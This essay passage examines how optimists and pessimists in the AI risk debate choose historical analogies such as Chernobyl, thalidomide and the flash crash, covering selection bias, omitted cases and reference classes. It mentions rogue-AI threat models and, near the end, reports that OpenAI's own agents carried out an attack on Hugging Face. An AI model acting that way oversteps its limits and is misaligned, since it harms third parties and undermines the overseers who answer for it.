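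Andreessen comes closest to meeting the standard when he writes about jobs. He raises the main difference between AI and earlier machines, that AI might replace all human labour rather than only some, and answers that prices would fall almost to zero and people would start new industries. Readers can assess that economic argument without any history. But he also writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", and Jacobs points out that few people still tend looms. The handloom weavers and their children lived through decades of decline, which a statement about the whole economy does not account for.

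| Hendrycks and colleagues' examples | How they turned out | What they use them for |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, asbestos, radium, tobacco, CFCs, thalidomide, social media, the Heartbleed software bug | People discovered the harm or flaw late | How dangers stay hidden |
| Challenger, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, a 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk | Three disasters and one contained accident | How accidents happen without competition |
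| The Ford Pinto, the Boeing 737 MAX, the Bhopal gas leak | Disasters | How competition undermines safety |
| The Cuban missile crisis, a false missile warning in 1983, the nuclear arms race, the flash crash, an automated American cyber-defence system | Mostly close calls or quick recoveries | How rivalry and automation escalate |
| A 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo, the Black Death, an ancient use of infected sheep in war, state bioweapons programmes, COVID-19 | Mostly disasters | What attackers and pathogens can do |
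| Rutherford, Fermi, the Wright brothers | They underestimated a technology | How progress surprises experts |
| Warmongering newspapers, greenhouse emissions, a bounty on rats in Hanoi, Nazism, the Red Scare, Lyndon Johnson on Vietnam, Volkswagen's emissions tests | Harm or failure | How goals go wrong and people deceive |
| Conquistadors, Neanderthals, mammoths | The weaker side suffered or died out | What a stronger group can do |
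| An attack on Ukraine's power grid, North Korean thefts, a hidden back door in Unix, Bitcoin, illegal websites | Limited or uncertain harm | What a rogue AI could do, and why people might fail to stop it |
| The fear of igniting the atmosphere, missile launch codes set to eight zeros | No disaster | How people tolerate danger |
| The agricultural and industrial revolutions, machine looms, Wassily Leontief's 1952 forecast about jobs, teams of humans and chess computers | Mixed | How change speeds up and machines replace people |
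| Well-run reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, CERN, the tracking of uranium, risk officers in finance and medicine | Success | How to keep control |

About half of these 56 examples ended in serious harm, and six are successes. Hendrycks and colleagues have a reasonable defence for this imbalance, since they say they are asking what could go wrong, as risk managers do. They use most of their examples to explain a mechanism. They also look for cases that ended differently, pairing accidents caused by competition with accidents that happened without it and asking what well-run reactors and aircraft carriers have in common.

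That last comparison also has a selection problem. The researchers who first described "high reliability organisations" picked them because they had few accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the resulting theory on the American nuclear arsenal, a case he had not chosen for its success, and reported many more close calls than the theory had led him to expect. His finding helps the pessimists, and an advocate of safety culture who relies on aircraft carriers should mention it.

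Other omissions also weaken the paper. It claims that experts "often" misjudge how soon a breakthrough will arrive, but supports this claim about frequency with only the three familiar stories. It says Rutherford dismissed energy from nuclear fission in 1933, five years before anyone had discovered fission. It says America came close to its own Chernobyl at Three Mile Island, but doesn't mention the containment building. It uses the fear of igniting the atmosphere to show that researchers sometimes accept a real chance of extinction, although Bethe had already found that the fire would not spread.

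Leontief's 1952 forecast that machines would replace more and more workers is an equally awkward choice. The United States had about 60 million employed people that year and about 161 million in 2023. The authors do note that AI, unlike earlier machines, may do everything a worker can, which could eventually prove him right, but they don't tell readers how his forecast has fared so far.

They use the story of Stanislav Petrov to argue against letting machines retaliate. In 1983 a Soviet computer reported incoming American missiles, and Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was false. But the episode is also a warning about drastic precautions, which they don't mention, because acting on the false alarm could have killed millions of people.

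The paper mentions thalidomide only as a drug whose harm emerged late. It later proposes that AI companies should have to provide positive evidence of safety before they train or release a system. Kelsey made Richardson-Merrell do almost exactly that, so the paper omits the best evidence for its own proposal.

### Two texts from 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* make a good later pair, because Barnett co-wrote the second as a reply to the first.

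Yudkowsky and Soares follow two of the rules when they compare Chernobyl with Chicago Pile-1 and stress that physicists understood reactors much better than anyone understands AI. But they leave out Three Mile Island, and they reject ordinary technologies as a guide to superintelligence more readily than they reject reactors.

Barnett and his co-authors illustrate repeated correction with cars, planes and electricity, which all ended well. By Barnett's 2024 standard, they should also have looked for technologies that people corrected too slowly. Leaded petrol is an obvious example. Companies began selling it in 1923, after doctors had warned about lead, and drivers could still buy it somewhere in the world until 2021. This example is still consistent with repeated correction, since people did eventually correct the mistake, but they took almost a century and the exposed children could not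 get their health back.

The essay follows Barnett's other advice better. It also argues from AI itself, pointing to how much more controllable language models have become. Readers can test that claim without deciding whether AI is like a car.

| Rule | Andreessen | Hendrycks and colleagues | Yudkowsky and Soares | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the use | Yes, frequency | Usually | Yes, mechanism | Yes, mechanism |
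| Fixes the cases in advance | No | No | No | No |
| Finds a similar case that ended differently | No | Sometimes | Yes, for reactors | No |
| Counts contained failures and false alarms | Only false alarms | Mainly contained failures | Some contained failures | Only contained failures |
| Names the main difference from AI | Only for jobs | Often, if it makes AI look worse | Yes | Yes, but disputes it |
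| Accepts an opponent's similar inference | No | Does not discuss it | Partly | Partly |

None of the writers in the table chose their cases in advance. This is normal in books and essays, where examples serve to clarify an argument, and it does no harm as long as the argument is only about mechanisms. It weakens Andreessen's argument most because his main historical claim is about frequency. Four texts are too few to show which side is worse, and a different selection could have included a more careful optimist or a more careless pessimist.

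### What the omissions change

The next table applies the same test to the main cases in the debate. The entries in its last column depend on which claim is made about a case, because the same omission can invalidate one claim but not another.

| Case | Usual claim | Usual omission | Effect of restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | People can lose control of a machine with a narrow margin | Earlier warnings, and decades of safe operation | The claim survives, but not as a claim about how often reactors explode |
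| Three Mile Island | A careful industry nearly had a catastrophe | The containment building worked | The lesson changes, because a barrier protected people from the operators' mistakes |
| Thalidomide | Companies should prove safety before selling | The American refusal, and the patients whom later delays harmed | The case for approval gets stronger, and so does the case for counting its cost |
| The 2008 crisis | Complex systems fail and experts miss the signs | Contained crises, recoveries and mistaken warnings | The claim survives, but 2008 was unusually severe |
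| The flash crash | Simple programs can produce results nobody intended | The circuit breaker, and the cancelled trades | The claim survives, but the crash is poor evidence of lost control |
| Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright | Experts dismiss technologies that are about to arrive | The context of each remark, and forecasts that proved right | Experts can be wrong, but the stories don't show how often |
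| Igniting the atmosphere | Scientists gambled with extinction | The calculation that ruled it out | The claim fails |
| Coffee, trains and electricity | Fears of new technology are foolish | Fears that came true | The general claim fails, though some of the fears were foolish |
| The 88 supposed false alarms | Governments regulate imaginary dangers | Evidence that many of the dangers were real | The claim fails for most of the list, but false alarms are still common by Mazur's count |
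| The 1976 swine flu programme | Early action wastes money and hurts people | The real chance of a pandemic, and the option of storing the vaccine | Buying the vaccine looks reasonable, but injecting it so early does not |
| Nanotechnology | Pessimists have wrongly predicted a runaway technology before | Nobody ever built the machines, whereas AI exists | The forecast was still wrong on its date, but it says less about AI |

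The pessimists' examples are more reliable as accounts of how things go wrong than as evidence of how often they do. The main lessons of Chernobyl, the 2008 crisis and the flash crash still hold. Pessimists should completely drop only the atmosphere story, and they most need to revise their account of Three Mile Island.

Pessimists also leave out facts that would help their case, such as the ignored warnings before Chernobyl and Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide. A critic who accuses them of dishonesty therefore needs more evidence than a missing example.

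### Choosing the class

A pessimist and an optimist could follow all six rules and still disagree, because AI belongs to many classes at once. John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). In his example, nine in ten English people who move to Madeira become less healthy, but nine in ten people with tuberculosis who move there get better. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but the first implies that moving would probably harm him and the second implies that it would probably help.

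The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For John Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis, if there were enough data on them. For AI, the narrowest relevant class is machines more capable than people at almost everything, and it has no members yet. Broader classes have many members but leave out the feature that worries pessimists.

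The size of the class matters even when none of its members ended in catastrophe. A rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised gives a rough estimate of an event's chance when it has not happened in *n* cases:

chance in the next case = 1 / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that every possible rate was equally likely to begin with. An optimist who counts 1,000 inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, gets a chance of about 0.1 per cent that the next one will. A pessimist who counts only three technologies as powerful enough to do so gets 20 per cent, even though none of those did either. The possibility principle supports using the smaller class but doesn't determine which technologies belong in it, and few people would trust an estimate based on three cases.

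People who are unsure which class applies can divide their confidence between classes. This makes the disagreement easier to see but doesn't end it. Suppose one class has a 1 per cent rate of disaster and another has 30 per cent. Someone who gives the dangerous class a weight of 10 per cent gets an overall risk of 3.9 per cent (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), while someone who weights the classes equally gets 15.5 per cent. The two may agree about every historical fact and differ only in the weights.

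One of Barnett's readers called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with a different one. The reader proposed treating a class as good to the extent that people on both sides accept it. This test is sensible for ordinary forecasts, such as how long a building project will take. For AI, it may rule out every class, because the two sides disagree about the feature that decides which class fits.

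The two sides can still narrow the dispute by naming the features that put a technology in one class or the other, then looking for those features in AI. If AI belongs with cars and planes, people should be able to notice its failures quickly and correct them before they spread. If it belongs with Chernobyl's reactor, a small change should sometimes cause a sudden loss of control. Some of this can be measured. OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and both sides would learn more from tracking whether that interval shrinks or grows as systems improve than from another historical example.
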